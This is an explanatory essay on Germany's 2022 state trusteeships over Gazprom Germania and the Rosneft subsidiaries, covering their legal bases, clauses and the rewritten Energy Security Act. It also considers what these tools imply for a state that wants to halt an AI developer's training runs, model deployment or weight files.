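# Germany's state control of Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland since 2022, and what it implies for stopping an AI developer

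## The companies, the authorities and the kinds of state control

In 2022 the German government took control of the German subsidiaries of the Russian energy groups Gazprom and Rosneft without buying them. On 4 April it transferred the voting rights in Gazprom Germania, the parent company of a gas trading and storage group, to the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates energy and other networks. On 16 September it did the same with Rosneft's two oil companies in Berlin. The state took ownership of Gazprom Germania before the end of that year. It still controls the Rosneft companies, and an order of 27 February 2026 extended that control "for an unlimited period", according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management* page.

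The two cases also bear on how a state could quickly stop an AI developer, meaning a company that trains and runs advanced general-purpose AI models. A fine leaves the same people in charge, and a purchase needs a willing seller. Germany instead replaced whoever gave the managers their orders, and the change took effect before any court had reviewed it. The comparison is difficult, though, because Germany took control out of fear that gas storage sites and refineries would stop running, whereas a state would use the same instrument on an AI developer to make it stop.

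### The two company groups

Gazprom set up Gazprom Germania in 1990 to sell Russian natural gas in Germany and western Europe. The company is now called Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE). Its management report for 2022, *Lagebericht 2022*, lists 36 direct and indirect holdings in 16 countries, mainly in gas trading, storage and transport. The parent company in Berlin mainly holds these stakes and provides services to the group. Whoever controls its managers therefore controls the subsidiaries indirectly, by deciding how the managers use the parent's rights in them. The subsidiaries' own holdings are controlled in the same way, in some cases under foreign company law.

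Until March 2022, Gazprom in St Petersburg owned Gazprom export LLC, which owned all the shares in Gazprom Germania. On 25 March Gazprom export moved those shares to another Russian subsidiary, Gazprom export business services LLC. Six days later a company called Palmary received 0.1 per cent of that subsidiary, and the other 99.9 per cent went to the subsidiary itself. Because shares that a company holds in itself carry no votes, Palmary's 0.1 per cent gave it every vote in the subsidiary and, through it, in Gazprom Germania, although the German government had not approved the transfer and its legal effect was still pending.

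The two Rosneft companies are Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH. Together they hold just under 12 per cent of Germany's oil refining capacity, according to the published order covering them, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz's *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes* (2022). Rosneft Deutschland buys crude oil, has it processed at refineries it partly owns, and sells its share of the output. RN Refining & Marketing imports crude, more than half of it from Russia in 2022, and handles accounting, reporting and cash management for Rosneft Deutschland, its only customer.

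Their most important asset is the PCK refinery at Schwedt, near the Polish border. Rosneft Deutschland owns 37.5 per cent of it directly, and RN Refining & Marketing owns 66.7 per cent of a holding company that has another 25 per cent, giving the two a combined share of about 54 per cent. Schwedt made about 10.3 million tonnes of oil products in 2021, including 3.7 million tonnes of diesel. It supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport, and it heats homes in the town. The refinery can process only a limited number of crude types, and its crude came from Russia through the Druzhba pipeline.

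Rosneft Deutschland also has stakes in the MiRO refinery in Karlsruhe, in the Bayernoil refinery at Vohburg and Neustadt in Bavaria, and in companies that own oil pipelines in Germany, Austria, Italy and France. It shares ownership of all three refineries. Schwedt's shareholders run the plant jointly through a consortium, and the company named after the refinery only processes their crude, without making a profit.

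The Moscow parent, Rosneft Oil Company, owns both German companies through its subsidiary Rosneft Foreign Projects LLC, which holds RN Refining & Marketing directly and Rosneft Deutschland through a Luxembourg company, Rosneft Holdings Ltd. S.A. The ownership chain also appears, without the names of the two intermediate companies, in *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, the March 2023 judgment in which Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) dismissed Rosneft's challenge.

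### Why votes are enough

Gazprom Germania, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing are all GmbHs, German limited companies. This legal form gives shareholders unusually direct control over management. Under the limited company act (*GmbHG*, in an official English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection), each euro of a share carries one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides. The shareholders appoint the managing directors and may dismiss them at any time, though dismissed directors may still have claims to pay under their contracts. Directors must respect the limits that shareholder resolutions place on them, and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht interprets the act as also allowing shareholders to give them instructions.

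A company's articles of association can limit this, for instance by allowing dismissal only on important grounds, such as a serious breach of duty. But three quarters of the votes cast are enough to amend the articles, so a body that holds all the votes can amend them alone.

Shareholders have less control over managers in a German stock corporation, the form that large listed companies use. Its general meeting cannot challenge a management decision, according to Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, whereas the shareholders of a limited company may instruct the managers at any time. A supervisory board, not the general meeting, chooses the managers, so a state that acquired the votes in a stock corporation would have to work through the board first. Germany was able to intervene quickly partly because Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland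 were limited companies.

Even in a limited company, instructions bind the directors only towards the company and have no effect on outsiders. If a director ignores a shareholder resolution and signs a contract, the other party can generally hold the company to it. The Rosneft order addresses this risk with a separate clause that lets the directors dispose of company assets only with the Federal Network Agency's consent. The court read the clause as ensuring that the companies can take no decision affecting their assets against the agency's will.

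The federal economics ministry (BMWK in 2022, BMWE today) issued the orders, and the Federal Network Agency exercises the voting rights. When such an order is made under the Energy Security Act, a 1974 law that Parliament rewrote in 2022, challenges go directly to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig, whose decision cannot be appealed to another administrative court.

### Four degrees of intervention

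The mildest step is a letter of comfort, which needs no special statute. In it, a public authority explains to a company's banks, insurers and suppliers why the company matters and asks them to keep dealing with it. In corporate finance the term usually refers to a parent company's assurance about its subsidiary's debts, but the German energy letters contain no promise to pay anyone. A good example is the Bundesnetzagentur's *Information on Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, written in 2023. It describes the companies' role in the oil supply and says it is of "paramount interest" to Germany that partners continue their business "in the usual manner and without additional restrictions or changes". The owner loses nothing by such a letter, and the recipients are free to ignore it. The agency already controlled the companies when it wrote this one, so a letter can accompany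 a stronger measure as well as precede it.

A trusteeship goes much further, because the state transfers the voting rights in a company to a public body, the trustee, while the owner keeps the shares. (The agency's English pages call this "fiduciary management".) The Rosneft order excludes the shareholders from voting and gives the Federal Network Agency the right to dismiss, appoint and instruct directors. The companies bear the costs of the trusteeship. SEFE, which was itself under the agency's control for some months, describes the trustee's position as similar to a shareholder's, but without any part in the company's assets. The April 2022 order over Gazprom Germania was based on a different statute, the Foreign Trade Act, but transferred the voting rights in the same way.

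On paper, an owner without votes keeps considerable rights under section 17 of the Energy Security Act, the basis of the first Rosneft order. The trustee may not transfer the shares, and may transfer company assets only where this is necessary to preserve the company's value, although a later provision, section 17b, permits further transfers for the sake of energy supply, against compensation. The owner may still sell the shares and subscribe to new ones. For these reasons, and because each order could last no more than six months before a fresh review, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that section 17 regulates the use of property and does not authorise its removal.

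On the day the order took effect, Rosneft's *Company's Statement* (2022) called the decision illegal and "in essence" an expropriation. The complaint is partly fair, since an owner who cannot vote cannot run the business, but it is wrong about title, which Rosneft kept. The distinction affects what an owner can claim. The German constitution allows expropriation only with compensation, whereas an owner under a section 17 trusteeship can claim a payment only if the effects go beyond the burdens that property owners must ordinarily accept for the common good.

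A forced change of capital alters the shares themselves. Section 17a of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *EnSiG* (2025), the official text of the Energy Security Act, allows this only for companies already under trusteeship. The economy ministry can dissolve a company's reserves, reduce its capital to cover losses, or increase its capital and reserve the new shares for the state development bank KfW or a federally owned company. Suppose a company has share capital of €100 million and the ministry orders it to issue another €300 million to a federal company. The old owner keeps all its shares, but its portion of the votes and profits falls from 100% to 25%. If the ministry first writes the old capital down to zero, as it did at Gazprom Germania in November 2022, the old owner keeps nothing except a possible claim to compensation.

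Before issuing such an order, the ministry must normally hear the owner and offer it the chance to carry out the measure voluntarily. It may skip the hearing if holding one would endanger the order's purpose. The federal government owes compensation based on the company's market value.

The last degree of control is expropriation, in which the shares pass outright to KfW or a federally owned company by a regulation that the economics ministry issues in agreement with the finance ministry. The government's 2022 bill described this power as the *ultima ratio*, or last resort, and section 18 accordingly allows it only if a temporary trusteeship would not be sufficient. The former owner can claim the market value of what it lost, with interest, but has no right to get the company back. The state must privatise expropriated companies again once the energy supply permits, but no person or company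 can enforce that duty in court.

A foreign owner may not be entitled to compensation. Both the capital provisions and the expropriation provisions grant it only to claimants who can invoke the property guarantee of the German constitution, and the court did not decide whether the Rosneft companies could. Germany's obligations under investment treaties also apply.

The ranking follows legal form more closely than economic effect. Writing the old shares down to zero and issuing new ones to the state leaves the old owner no better off than expropriation does, even though none of its shares are transferred.

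### What "stopping" an AI developer can mean

A state that held all the votes in an AI developer would still have to decide what to tell the managers, because "stop" could mean at least three different things.

Stopping an AI developer might mean ending a training run. In training, a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters (its weights) on large clusters of specialised chips, often over weeks or months. Engineers can end a run quickly, but they save the weights at intervals in case hardware fails, and can resume from the last saved copy. Ending a run may therefore only pause it unless someone also controls the saved copies and the chips.

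Withdrawal from use applies to a model that already works. Developers typically sell access through their own applications, interfaces for other companies' software and cloud providers, and their staff use the same models internally. An order to close public access would not stop internal use, so an order to withdraw the model completely would have to name both. Withdrawal is also incomplete if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

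Securing the model's files is a separate task. It means controlling who can read, copy, move or delete them, whether the threat comes from thieves, employees or an owner who wants to move the model abroad. This matters because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. While the files are secured, the model can still serve customers and the company can still train its successor.

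This third meaning comes closest to something the German trustee does. In its 2023 letter, the Bundesnetzagentur undertook to prevent an "uncontrolled outflow of funds" from the Rosneft companies and to allow payments only to keep the business running. A bank has to carry out a transfer, and the transfer reduces the account balance. But copying a file leaves the original in place, and the trustee might not learn of the copy for some time.

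## April 2022: the first order over Gazprom Germania

### Gazprom's exit

Gazprom Germania was already in trouble when Gazprom gave up ownership. In the last week of March 2022, clients and business partners were refusing to deal with Gazprom's European subsidiaries because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *Russia's Gazprom Exits German Unit; New Owner Isn't Disclosed* (2022). The German government was weighing its options for Wingas, a Gazprom Germania subsidiary that supplied about a fifth of the German gas market. On 31 March the business daily Handelsblatt reported that the economics ministry was considering expropriating the German units of Gazprom and Rosneft, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Gazprom exits German business amid row over pricing* (2022).

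Gazprom gave up its German business on the same day. Gazprom export had already moved the shares to Gazprom export business services (GPEBS) on 25 March, so the Handelsblatt report cannot have prompted the whole manoeuvre. According to SEFE, Gazprom Germania and the Gazprom group also settled the loans and pooled cash balances between them that month and terminated the contracts. On 31 March Gazprom withdrew from GPEBS, leaving Palmary with all the votes.

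The public learned of the exit on Friday 1 April, when Gazprom announced that it had "terminated" its participation in Gazprom Germania and all its assets, as S&P Global's *Gazprom says has 'terminated' participation in German subsidiary Gazprom Germania* (2022) reported. Gazprom gave no reason and did not name the new owner. The ministry could not establish who was behind Palmary, or whether GPEBS still had any connection with Gazprom. According to *The curious case of Gazprom Germania* (2022), by the law firm Linklaters, public sources suggested that Palmary's chief executive was a Russian DJ with no experience in the energy business.

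Also on 1 April, GPEBS passed a notarised shareholders' resolution to liquidate Gazprom Germania voluntarily and instructed the managers to carry it out. Completing the liquidation would have ended the legal existence of a company whose subsidiaries ran the largest gas storage site in western Europe.

### Why the ministry treated the resolution as unlawful

Germany screens foreign purchases of companies that operate critical infrastructure, meaning large installations whose failure would cause serious shortages or endanger public safety. A buyer from outside the European Union and the European Free Trade Association must notify the economics ministry if it acquires 10 per cent or more of the votes in such a company, even indirectly, and must wait for clearance before completing the purchase. Palmary had acquired all the votes without notifying the ministry.

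Two provisions of the Foreign Trade Act then applied. Section 15(3) makes such an acquisition "provisionally invalid", in the English translation in Respectus' *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013). It has no legal effect until the ministry clears it or lets the deadlines for a prohibition pass, and then it counts as valid from the start. In the meantime, section 15(4) forbids anyone to exercise the voting rights associated with the acquisition. Without that ban, a buyer could dissolve a company while the ministry was still reviewing the acquisition.

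The ministry concluded that Palmary was not the new indirect owner and that the liquidation resolution broke the voting ban. In *Eine “treue Hand” für schwere Zeiten*, a legal commentary published three days after the order, even Tietje (2022), a critic of the order, saw no obvious legal problem with this part of the reasoning.

But the ban alone would have protected the company poorly, because it relied on the buyer to obey it, and the ministry thought this buyer had shown no intention of following the investment rules. Breaking those rules can bring up to five years in prison, but that is less likely to deter people in St Petersburg whose identity the German authorities did not know.

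The ban also seems to have had a gap. It covers the votes a buyer gains through an acquisition. If the transfer was invalid, Gazprom export still owned the shares, and nothing in section 15(4) clearly prevented it from voting for the same liquidation.

### The legal basis of the order

On Monday 4 April the ministry closed both gaps with an administrative act, a binding decision by an authority in a single case. Section 6(1) of the Foreign Trade Act allows such an act to restrict transactions and actions in foreign trade, or to require actions, to avert a danger to an interest listed in section 4(1). The ministry relied on the fourth listed interest, the public order or security of Germany or another EU member state.

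The order's formal justification was that the buyer's conduct immediately endangered a proper assessment of the purchase. *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* (2022), a note by the law firm Raue from the following day, summarizes this reasoning, which also cited the company's outstanding importance for the gas supply. In public, the ministry put more weight on the gas supply. Economics minister Robert Habeck said in the BMWK's announcement (2022) that the order served to protect public security and maintain supply, although he added that supply was secure at that moment.

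The economics ministry normally needs the agreement of the Foreign Office and the finance ministry for an act under section 6(1). This order fell under section 13(6), which in urgent cases only requires the economics ministry to consult them and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, so neither ministry could have vetoed it.

The owner could not delay the order either. The ministry did not have to deliver papers to a shareholder it could not identify, because an act under section 6 can take effect on publication in the Federal Gazette. A court challenge does not suspend such an act, so the agency would have kept the voting rights while any case was pending.

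### The four clauses

The first clause placed all voting rights from shares in Gazprom Germania under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency until 30 September 2022. The second barred the shareholders from voting. Because this ban applied to whoever the shareholders were, the ministry could act without first settling whether Gazprom export, GPEBS or Palmary was the true owner.

The third clause transferred the votes to the agency and gave it the same rights over the managing directors as the later Rosneft order did. Raue read this as giving the agency all the powers of a sole shareholder, including amending the articles of association, approving large loans and supply contracts, and buying or selling stakes in other companies. It could also replace the managers of the subsidiaries. The right to profits stayed with the owner, but the agency could restrict it by amending the articles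 or voting on the annual accounts.

Under the fourth clause, the company needed the agency's approval to manage or dispose of its assets, a safeguard much like the one in the Rosneft order.

None of the four clauses required the agency to keep the business running. That aim came from the reasons for the order and from the agency itself. Its president, Klaus Müller, said the business would continue "in a controlled manner", according to Hogan Lovells' *German Federal Network Agency takes over Gazprom Germania as trustee under foreign trade law* (2022). The same transfer of votes could in principle let a trustee shut a company down, if that served the purpose for which the law allowed the order.

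The order also had little direct effect on outsiders. Customers' contracts with Wingas and the storage company Astora continued, and neither the state nor the agency became a party to them or liable for them. Many such contracts allow one side to terminate if the other changes owner, but Raue thought customers could not use those clauses because, on the ministry's reading, Gazprom still indirectly owned the company.

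Clauses about financial deterioration were more dangerous. They let a customer demand collateral when a supplier's credit standing worsens, and terminate the contract if the supplier provides none. The credit agency Creditreform had suspended Gazprom Germania's rating on 1 April, and replacing the shareholder did not by itself help restore it. That required money or guarantees, which the order did not provide.

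The import contracts with Gazprom export were also at risk, because the share transfer was probably valid under Russian law, though provisionally invalid in Germany. The trusteeship might also have given Gazprom export grounds to terminate them. In May a Russian decree stopped all gas deliveries to the group.

### The trustee's first acts

Gazprom reacted on 5 April by withdrawing its representatives from the management bodies of Gazprom Germania and its subsidiaries. It also told the companies to stop using its trademarks, according to Interfax's *Gazprom recalling own managers, brand from Gazprom Germania assets* (2022).

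On 8 April the Bundesnetzagentur (2022) decided that the company would appoint Egbert Laege as administrator, with a full and general power of attorney, alongside the remaining managers. Laege had sat on the boards of the European Energy Exchange and the gas company E.ON Ruhrgas, so he knew the trade the regulator now oversaw as a shareholder. The power of attorney let him act for the company while the people who knew its contracts and systems stayed in their jobs.

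He became managing director on 10 June, after the agency dismissed his predecessor. The agency therefore waited nine weeks to use its most conspicuous power, the right to replace the company's legal head.

### Why the power was a stopgap

Section 6 is meant for short emergencies, when the government needs to act until a slower lawmaker can take over. Tietje explains that in 1992 Parliament created this power to intervene in individual cases because an ordinance (a regulation issued by the government under a statute) could take too long. Parliament amended the section in late 2019 so that Germany could apply United Nations sanctions at once, before the EU had adopted them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used it to restrict exports of medical protective equipment until the EU had its own rules.

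An order under section 6 generally expires after six months unless an ordinance imposes the same restriction. This order's end date, 30 September, fell four days before that limit. The ministry must also lift restrictions as soon as the reasons for them no longer apply, and the formal reason for this order was an assessment that would eventually end.

Prohibiting the purchase under the investment rules would have confirmed that Gazprom export still owned Gazprom Germania and ended the need to protect the assessment. It could therefore have weakened the case for keeping the voting rights from Gazprom. Two days after the order, *Energiesicherheit durch Außenwirtschaftsrecht* (2022), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argued that investment control could protect such companies from unknown buyers and dissolution in the short term, but that Germany would need another solution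 for the longer term. In June the ministry moved the trusteeship to the Energy Security Act.

The ministry's power also depended on how Gazprom left. If Gazprom export had kept the shares and voted openly for liquidation, there would have been no unnotified purchase to assess and no breach of the voting ban. The ministry could still have tried to argue that public security was in danger, but it would have had to make that argument differently.

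### Blocking a purchase or running a company

Lawyers agreed that the step was new. Cleary Trade Watch's *Germany Takes Over Control of German Gazprom Subsidiary by Using Unprecedented Measures* (2022) called the measures unprecedented. Tietje found the step politically and economically convincing but thought the ministry had used the wrong legal form.

Tietje starts from section 15(5) of the Foreign Trade Act, which provides for handing votes to a trustee where this is necessary for an orderly assessment or an effective prohibition, and lets the government regulate this by ordinance. The ministry acknowledged in its reasons that no such ordinance existed and instead issued an administrative act under section 6. Tietje argues that section 6 is an exception to the general freedom of foreign trade, so authorities must read it narrowly and may not use it to add to the act's other restrictions.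 He also calls the ministry's reasoning circular because it used the breach of section 15 to show a danger to public security, then used that danger to justify imposing, under section 6, a measure that section 15 reserves for an ordinance.

Tietje rejects the argument that a power to make general rules about trustees includes the smaller power to appoint one in a single case, because ordinances and administrative acts have different safeguards. The constitution sets special requirements for statutes that authorise ordinances, whereas an administrative act can take effect even if it later proves unlawful. Under the Foreign Trade Act, ordinances of this kind must also come from the federal government as a whole, and the Bundestag can demand their repeal within four months. The administrative act of 4 April came from one ministry after consultation.

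Other lawyers were less troubled by the order. Linklaters told clients that the existing rules allowed public authorities to take over voting rights in this way, and Hogan Lovells described section 6 as a tool for reacting to acute threats, sometimes within hours. Neither firm examined Tietje's objection, so their notes are weak evidence against it.

The objection is stronger against some clauses than others. Section 6 plainly allows restrictions on actions, such as barring the shareholders from voting, and that bar would have been enough to block the liquidation. Transferring the votes to a trustee is harder to fit into section 6, which mentions restrictions and duties to act but no trustee. But the ministry needed the transfer to run Gazprom Germania, because a company whose shareholders cannot vote has nobody to replace its managers or approve its accounts.

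The timing suggests that running the company was the more pressing aim. On 4 April the ministry said it was conducting an investment assessment, but its formal notices opening the procedure are dated 11 May. This was within the two-month limit, but by then the agency had controlled the company for more than five weeks. Tietje also warned that the order exposed Germany to a claim under its investment treaty with Russia.

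### Three days from notice to order

The order came three days after Gazprom's public notice of 1 April, with a weekend in between. It came four days after the Handelsblatt report and ten days after the first share transfer, which the public did not know about.

The three-day figure leaves out some preparation, since the government had been considering its options for Wingas earlier that week. The ministry also had an unusually clear case, with a missing notification and a notarised resolution that broke the voting ban. It could take the weekend to act because a liquidation is slow and needs the cooperation of managers, whereas an owner might need only hours to copy an AI model's weights to another country.

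## May to October 2022: Parliament rewrites the 1975 Energy Security Act

The April order over Gazprom Germania could not run past September, and it depended on an investment review of an unapproved sale. Rosneft had not tried to give up its German companies, so the same reasoning would not have applied to them. The law firm Oppenhoff pointed out in *Operation of critical infrastructures and public security* (2022) that the Foreign Trade Act provision used in April gave the ministry such powers only in certain situations connected with an acquisition. In May 2022 Parliament therefore added trusteeship and expropriation to the Energy Security Act, which had until then dealt mainly with fuel rationing.

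### A rationing law from the oil crisis

The Energy Security Act goes back to the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab exporters cut deliveries to countries that supported Israel. The Bundestag passed a first, temporary act that November, and the government used it to ban most private driving on four Sundays. The present act followed on 20 December 1974. Its short title included the year 1975 until the 2022 rewrite.

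The older part of the act lets the government regulate energy by ordinance. Section 1 of the consolidated *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1974) covers the production, transport, storage, distribution, use and maximum price of oil, gas, electricity and other forms of energy. The government can limit deliveries by time, place or quantity and reserve them for urgent purposes. It can also restrict driving by place, time, route, speed and type of user, as it did in 1973. Another section lets Germany restrict oil imports or require exports to meet its duties under the International Energy Program, a November 1974 agreement among oil-importing countries.

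Several conditions limit these powers. The energy supply must be in immediate danger or already disrupted, and market measures must be unable to fix the problem in time or at a proportionate cost. The government can write ordinances in advance, but most apply only after it formally determines that such a danger or disruption exists. An ordinance issued during a crisis can run for six months without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, but any extension requires that consent. The government must also withdraw or suspend its rationing rules once the danger has passed or if both chambers demand it.

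By April 2022 no government had declared a crisis under the 1975 act. Declaring one would not have helped much with Gazprom Germania, because the act's powers concerned energy and the equipment for supplying it. An ordinance could have made a gas trader serve hospitals before factories, but it could not have replaced the trader's managers or stopped the shareholders from dissolving the company.

The rewrite also extended the rationing rules to explicitly include energy saving. The drafters suggested that an ordinance might require employers to offer office staff work from home, and require staff to accept where they could. The maximum fine for breaking a rationing rule rose from €25,000 to €100,000. The more important change was a new chapter of "special measures" that the ministry can take against individual companies without declaring an energy crisis.

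### From bill to law in 24 days

The governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats introduced the bill on 26 April 2022, about three weeks after the Gazprom Germania order. The bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975 und anderer energiewirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2022), gives as one of its reasons that unclear influence and legal relationships at operators of critical infrastructure were endangering the operators' work. Its summary names no company, but the description fits Gazprom Germania.

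The bill moved quickly partly because members of the Bundestag introduced it. A government bill goes first to the Bundesrat, which normally has six weeks to comment, whereas a bill from the parliamentary groups goes straight to the Bundestag.

The energy committee finished its work on 11 May. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie* (2022), the coalition and the Left party voted for the amended bill, the far-right AfD voted against it, and the conservative CDU/CSU abstained. The full Bundestag passed it the next day, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975 und anderer energiewirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2022). The act is dated 20 May, 24 days after the bill, and took effect the day after its publication in the Federal Law Gazette.

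The committee left the wording of section 17, the trusteeship provision, unchanged but tightened the rules on expropriation. The draft had stated only that expropriated companies "should" return to private ownership. The committee made this a duty and required the ministry to report to the Bundestag on progress every two years. It also required the Bundestag's consent to any ordinance on the details of expropriation, although consent counts as given if the Bundestag has not dealt with the text within three sitting weeks.

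Another amendment exempted trusteeships and expropriations from German competition law, including merger control. Without it, the state might have needed clearance from the competition authority before taking over a company. The exemption does not cover a later privatisation.

The committee also proposed a resolution asking the government to rely on market mechanisms, use the mildest possible measures, and interfere with property only as far as necessary. Only the coalition supported it. Such a resolution does not bind the ministry, but the German constitution already requires any interference with property to be proportionate, so an owner can still argue in court that a measure went further than necessary.

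Parliament kept adding to the new chapters over the following year:

| Act | Main additions on control of companies and related powers |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2022 | Trusteeship (section 17) and expropriation of shares (sections 18 to 23) |
| 8 July 2022 | Easier state rescues of energy companies (section 29) and ordinances to prevent a crisis (section 30) |
| October 2022 | Capital measures at companies under trusteeship (section 17a) |
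| Late 2022 | Expropriation of movable goods for gas pipelines (section 23a) |
| 23 June 2023 | Transfer of assets from companies under trusteeship (section 17b) |

The July additions were part of a law mainly about reserve power plants, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Bereithaltung von Ersatzkraftwerken zur Reduzierung des Gasverbrauchs im Stromsektor* (2022). Section 23a came from another bill, meant to speed up gas infrastructure projects, which is covered in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie*. The section lets the ministry take movable goods needed to build gas pipelines, but only if the builder has seriously tried and failed to buy them. The ministry can also let the builder see and use technical documents. Once the right to use them ends, the builder must return the documents and destroy any copies. A rule about copies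 is unusual in this statute, which otherwise deals with shares, fuel and equipment, none of which can be copied.

### When the ministry may order a trusteeship

Section 17 applies to companies that operate critical infrastructure in the energy sector. It uses the definition of critical infrastructure in the BSI Act, Germany's law on IT security. That definition, reproduced in a teaching handout from TH Wildau, a technical university near Berlin, covers eight sectors, including health, water, finance, and information technology and telecommunications. A company that operates critical infrastructure only in the other seven sectors is not exposed to a trusteeship under this act.

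Within the energy sector, the section covers electricity, gas, fuel, heating oil and district heating, provided the installations exceed certain thresholds. The drafters pointed out that it also covers gas traders, as well as parent companies that run no infrastructure themselves but have affiliates that do. Gazprom Germania was such a parent. The section exempts companies wholly owned by public bodies from Germany or other countries in the European Economic Area, but not companies owned by the Russian state.

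The ministry must then establish both a concrete danger that, without a trusteeship, the company will not do its part in supplying energy, and a threat to the security of supply. If a refinery were about to close but neighbouring plants had enough spare capacity to replace it, the ministry could not order a trusteeship, because supply would be safe. It also could not order one if the whole country were short of gas but the company was working normally.

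Neither condition requires the owner to have done anything wrong. In April the ministry had relied on a missing notification and a breach of the voting ban. Under section 17 it only has to show what is likely to happen to the company and to the energy supply. The danger can come from others, such as banks and suppliers that no longer want to deal with the company, as the ministry argued for the Rosneft order in September.

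The section does not define "concrete danger". Oppenhoff concluded that the ministry therefore has broad discretion, though the firm noted that the wording is narrower than the test for measures under foreign trade law, which requires only an impairment of public interests. The discretion is probably smaller than the missing definition suggests, because the term comes from German police law, where it means a sufficient probability of harm, judged on what the authority knew or could have known when it acted. A court can check whether the ministry had enough facts for such a prediction, even if the prediction later proves wrong.

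If both dangers exist, Section 17 allows the economics ministry to issue the order without the agreement of another ministry or either chamber of Parliament. The order takes effect when it is published in the Federal Gazette.

The ministry can extend the six-month order by up to six months at a time if both dangers persist, and the act sets no limit on the number of extensions. The Deutscher Bundestag's 2022 bill describes a trusteeship as temporary by nature and estimates that it would cost the administration about €338,400 in staff time, assuming it lasts six months. The bill also says the state may expropriate a company if a trusteeship could only achieve its purpose by becoming permanent. But the act does not oblige the ministry to expropriate, so it can keep renewing a trusteeship instead.

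### What the trustee may do

Section 17(4) gives examples of what an order can contain, which closely follow the clauses of the April order, but other measures are also allowed. Tietje had objected that the ministry based its power to appoint a trustee on a provision that does not mention trustees. Section 17 removed that objection for later orders, but it did not make the April order retroactively lawful.

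Unlike the April order, the act also gives the trustee a task, which is to work in particular towards keeping the business running in line with its importance for the energy supply. This limits how the trustee can use the votes. A trustee under section 17 that closed a functioning refinery would be acting against the purpose of its appointment, even though a sole shareholder may close a profitable company for any reason or none. In this form, the provision would be almost useless to a state that wants a company to stop its main activity.

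When the drafters allowed the trustee to sell assets to preserve the company's value, they had fairly large sales in mind, including stakes in subsidiaries and, in some cases, the entire business. If the entire business were sold, the owner would still hold all the shares, but in a company that owned little besides the proceeds. A trustee who sells a subsidiary because it would otherwise become worthless is managing the owner's property, but the drafters considered it an expropriation to sell the subsidiary because the public needs it to have a different owner, and a trusteeship cannot justify an expropriation.

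The ban on transferring shares in the company itself follows the same reasoning. The drafters considered such a transfer an expropriation, whatever the trustee's motive, because the state would be acquiring property for its own purposes.

The company pays for the trusteeship and must advance money if the trustee asks. Oppenhoff expected owners to receive compensation only in special cases, and the procedure makes a claim harder. The owner can apply only within one month after the trusteeship ends, so each extension delays the claim. The economics ministry, which ordered the trusteeship, then sets the amount in agreement with the finance ministry. The owner can challenge the result in the administrative courts.

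### Capital, assets and shares

A trusteeship changes who controls a company but does not bring in money. This was a serious problem for Gazprom Germania, which had lost its credit rating and then its Russian gas. The state could lend to the company, but an investor who put in a large amount of capital would normally receive new shares, and under section 17 the old owner keeps its whole stake.

Section 17a closed the gap by allowing forced changes to a company's capital. The ministry may order such a change by administrative act only if there is a concrete danger that the business cannot otherwise continue in line with its importance for the energy supply. The authorities must enter the change in the commercial register without delay.

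The act also protects shareholders by preventing the ministry from writing down their shares to cover losses while the company still has large reserves. Before it reduces the capital for this purpose, the ministry must use up any profit carried forward and all reserves above 10 per cent of the capital that will remain. If it cuts the share capital from €50 million to €10 million, for example, the company may keep no more than €1 million in reserves, and if it cuts the capital to zero, the company may keep none.

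The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes und des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2023) added section 17b in June 2023, when the Rosneft companies were under trusteeship. The ban in section 17 protected Rosneft's shares in those companies, but the companies' refinery stakes counted as company assets, which the trustee could sell only to preserve value. Section 17b lets the trustee order a transfer to secure the energy supply, even if the company would lose nothing by keeping the stake.

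A transfer under section 17b must be necessary for both the functioning of the energy sector and security of supply, and the existing trusteeship must be insufficient. The economics ministry must consent, in agreement with the finance ministry, and must normally hear the owner first, as with capital measures. The buyer can be the federal government, a public company or a private one, but it may use the asset only to secure the energy supply. The federal government owes compensation at market value, minus whatever the buyer pays the company. If the government or a company it controls receives the asset, the duty to privatise also applies.

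Expropriation under sections 18 to 23 requires the same two findings, that it is necessary and that a trusteeship would not be enough. The drafters took the structure of these sections from an April 2009 act that let the state take over failing companies to stabilise the financial market. They noted that the ministry may expropriate without first trying a trusteeship if neither a trusteeship nor a negotiated purchase seems suitable. The ministry must publish its reasons in the Federal Gazette, and the drafters expected these to explain why the state could not buy the shares.

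An expropriation ordinance must name the property, the recipient and the time of transfer, but it need not yet state the compensation. The federal government can take shares in the operator, other rights that form part of its capital, and shares in companies that depend on it. It can also expropriate for the benefit of one of Germany's states if that state asks. Ownership passes at the time named in the ordinance, without any action by the old owner.

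### What an owner can achieve in court

In Germany, a lawsuit against an administrative act normally suspends the act until the court decides. Section 17 removes this suspension, as do the corresponding rules on capital measures and asset transfers. The owner can ask the Federal Administrative Court for urgent relief, but the trustee keeps the voting rights unless the court grants it.

The same court also decides the main case, whereas ordinary administrative cases can pass through three levels of courts, which often takes years. The drafters argued that the energy supply was so important that it required an early and final decision. Having only one level also helps the owner, because it does not have to win at every level while the trustee runs its company.

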